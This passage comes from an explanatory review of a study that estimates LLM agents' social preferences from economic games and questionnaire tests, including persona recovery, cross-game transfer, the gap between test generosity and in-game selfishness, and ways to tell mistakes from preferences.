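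The three models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played without a persona and with 24 personas, whose prompts described what the agent should value, such as its own money, equality, or only the environment. The researchers could then compare the preferences they had asked for with those they estimated. The table gives averages across models for the games and for a separate set of questionnaire-style tests.

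| Preference | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the weight on money | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the weight on money | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Weight on money | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Weight on money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Weight on inequality (negative means seeking it) | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.34 |

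The games clearly separate a model told to be selfish from one told to be selfless, but barely separate a weight of one third from one of one half. An evaluator could use such estimates to sort agents into broad types, but not to rank fairly similar agents.

Abels and colleagues tested whether the estimates describe anything stable by fitting the model to some scenarios and predicting choices in others. The full model predicted significantly better, in every game and on all six measures, than one that kept the intended preferences and estimated only the errors, so the agents' departures from their personas were partly systematic. Estimating only preferences, without errors, also generally made predictions worse.

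When estimates from one game were applied to another without adjustment, in most cases they predicted the model's moves at least as accurately as assuming that it would play its persona perfectly. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best, perhaps because that game combines a personal cost, as in the public goods game, with a loss that players can avert together, as in the shared resource game.

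This test is fairly easy to pass, because a perfect player never makes mistakes and allowing for mistakes improves predictions of an imperfect player. Since the researchers transferred preferences and errors together, the better predictions could come mostly from the errors. A more informative baseline would combine the intended preferences with the transferred errors, to show whether the transferred preferences still improve the predictions.

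Estimated preferences correlated well between games, often about as well as they correlated with the personas. This mostly shows that the models follow instructions consistently, since a model told to be selfish in two games should look selfish in both. However, the estimates for inequality generally agreed with each other better than with the personas, so some of the models' departures from their instructions seem to recur from game to game.

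### What models choose in tests and in play

Researchers often measure preferences with simple one-off choices, such as how to divide money with a passive stranger, or whether to keep money or pay to retire a pollution permit. Abels and colleagues gave the models fifteen such tests, with 220 choices in all, and fitted the same preferences to the answers.

Without a persona, all three models treated the other person's money as about as important as their own in the tests, and they put a high weight on the environment. In the games, they gave their partner's money almost no weight and the environment less weight than in the tests. A developer who relied on the tests would have expected far more generous agents.

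Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, since in the last round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan, the models still earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. The wording of the games probably didn't cause the selfishness either, because it described each choice as a community contribution or as effort on a community resource. The models may treat a question about splitting money with a stranger as a test of character, and a game with a payoff rule as a problem to solve.

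The games differ in how well they reveal selfishness. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen kept most of the money and left their partners with little, which fits an estimated partner's share near zero. Their partners did better in the other two games, although Muse and Qwen were estimated to be just as selfish there. Preventing a collective loss or avoiding overuse of a resource protects both players, so a partner's high earnings are poor evidence of the agent's goodwill.

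### Mistakes that pass for preferences

All these models treat mistakes as random, so that errors scatter choices around what the player wants. A misunderstanding moves them in one direction. Suppose a selfish player in the four-player example wrongly believes that, if it gives its token, each of the other three becomes 25 percentage points more likely to give. It then expects to gain an extra $3\times0.25\times m$, and values giving at

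$$-(1-m)+0.75m$$

This equals the value of giving for a player who puts a weight of 0.25 on others, so the two players behave identically at every MPCR and group size. They would also do so in the design of Goeree and colleagues, because others get the same return from the player's tokens as the player gets from others' tokens. No amount of data on these choices would reveal the mistake, and the model would fit both players equally well.

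Something like this may explain why Cotten and colleagues estimated altruism even towards computers. Researchers can detect a mistake that the statistics miss by giving players computer partners or asking them whether their choice affects what others do.

Abels and colleagues reduce the problem by telling the agent its partner's rule, but their calculations assume that the agent believes the rule and applies it correctly. In a game where a contributed token returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.7 to the partner, a selfish agent might mistake a partner with fixed contributions for one that copies its moves. It would then expect to lose 0.4 on each token now and get 0.7 back in the next round, so it would give everything until the last round and then nothing. The model might well fit this behavior as some concern for the partner combined with imprecise choices. Estimating one-round games separately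 would help, because the mistaken agent gives nothing in them, while an agent that cares about its partner still gives.

Defaults can cause a similar problem. An agent may open every game by contributing 5 of its 10 tokens, whatever the payoffs. The model can't fit this as repetition, because each game starts from a fresh prompt with no previous action. It can only fit the 5 through preferences, low precision or lapses.

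One of the persona results may be a misunderstanding of this kind. Models told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The same instruction is unlikely to have produced different values. The models may have had trouble predicting how their use would change the stock, as agents did in the fishery games, although Abels and colleagues note that the shared-resource game may also have been worse at revealing this preference. They also acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors jointly does not guarantee that the two can be uniquely separated. They used only one wording for each game and persona, so it is unknown how much the estimates would change with a different prompt.

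A good fit also doesn't settle which motive is at work, because an analysis can only find motives that its model includes. Ashley, Ball and Eckel, in *Motives for Giving*, reanalysed an experiment by Isaac and Walker that had supplied much of the data for Anderson and colleagues. They modelled how each player reacted to the previous round, with separate reactions for players who had given more than the others and those who had given less. They found support for a dislike of unequal earnings, but little for altruism or warm glow. Anderson and colleagues had found altruism in largely the same choices, but they used only the later rounds of each sequence and did not model reactions to others.

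An evaluator can check such a model before trusting it by fitting it to artificial players whose workings are known. If the model rates a selfish program as generous when the program miscounts the remaining rounds, a real agent with the same rating could be making the same error. The evaluator could also ask the agent, in separate calls, what payoff it expects from each action, and fit the model to those answers instead of the true payoffs. An agent that seems generous under the true payoffs but selfish under the payoffs it reported has probably misread the game.
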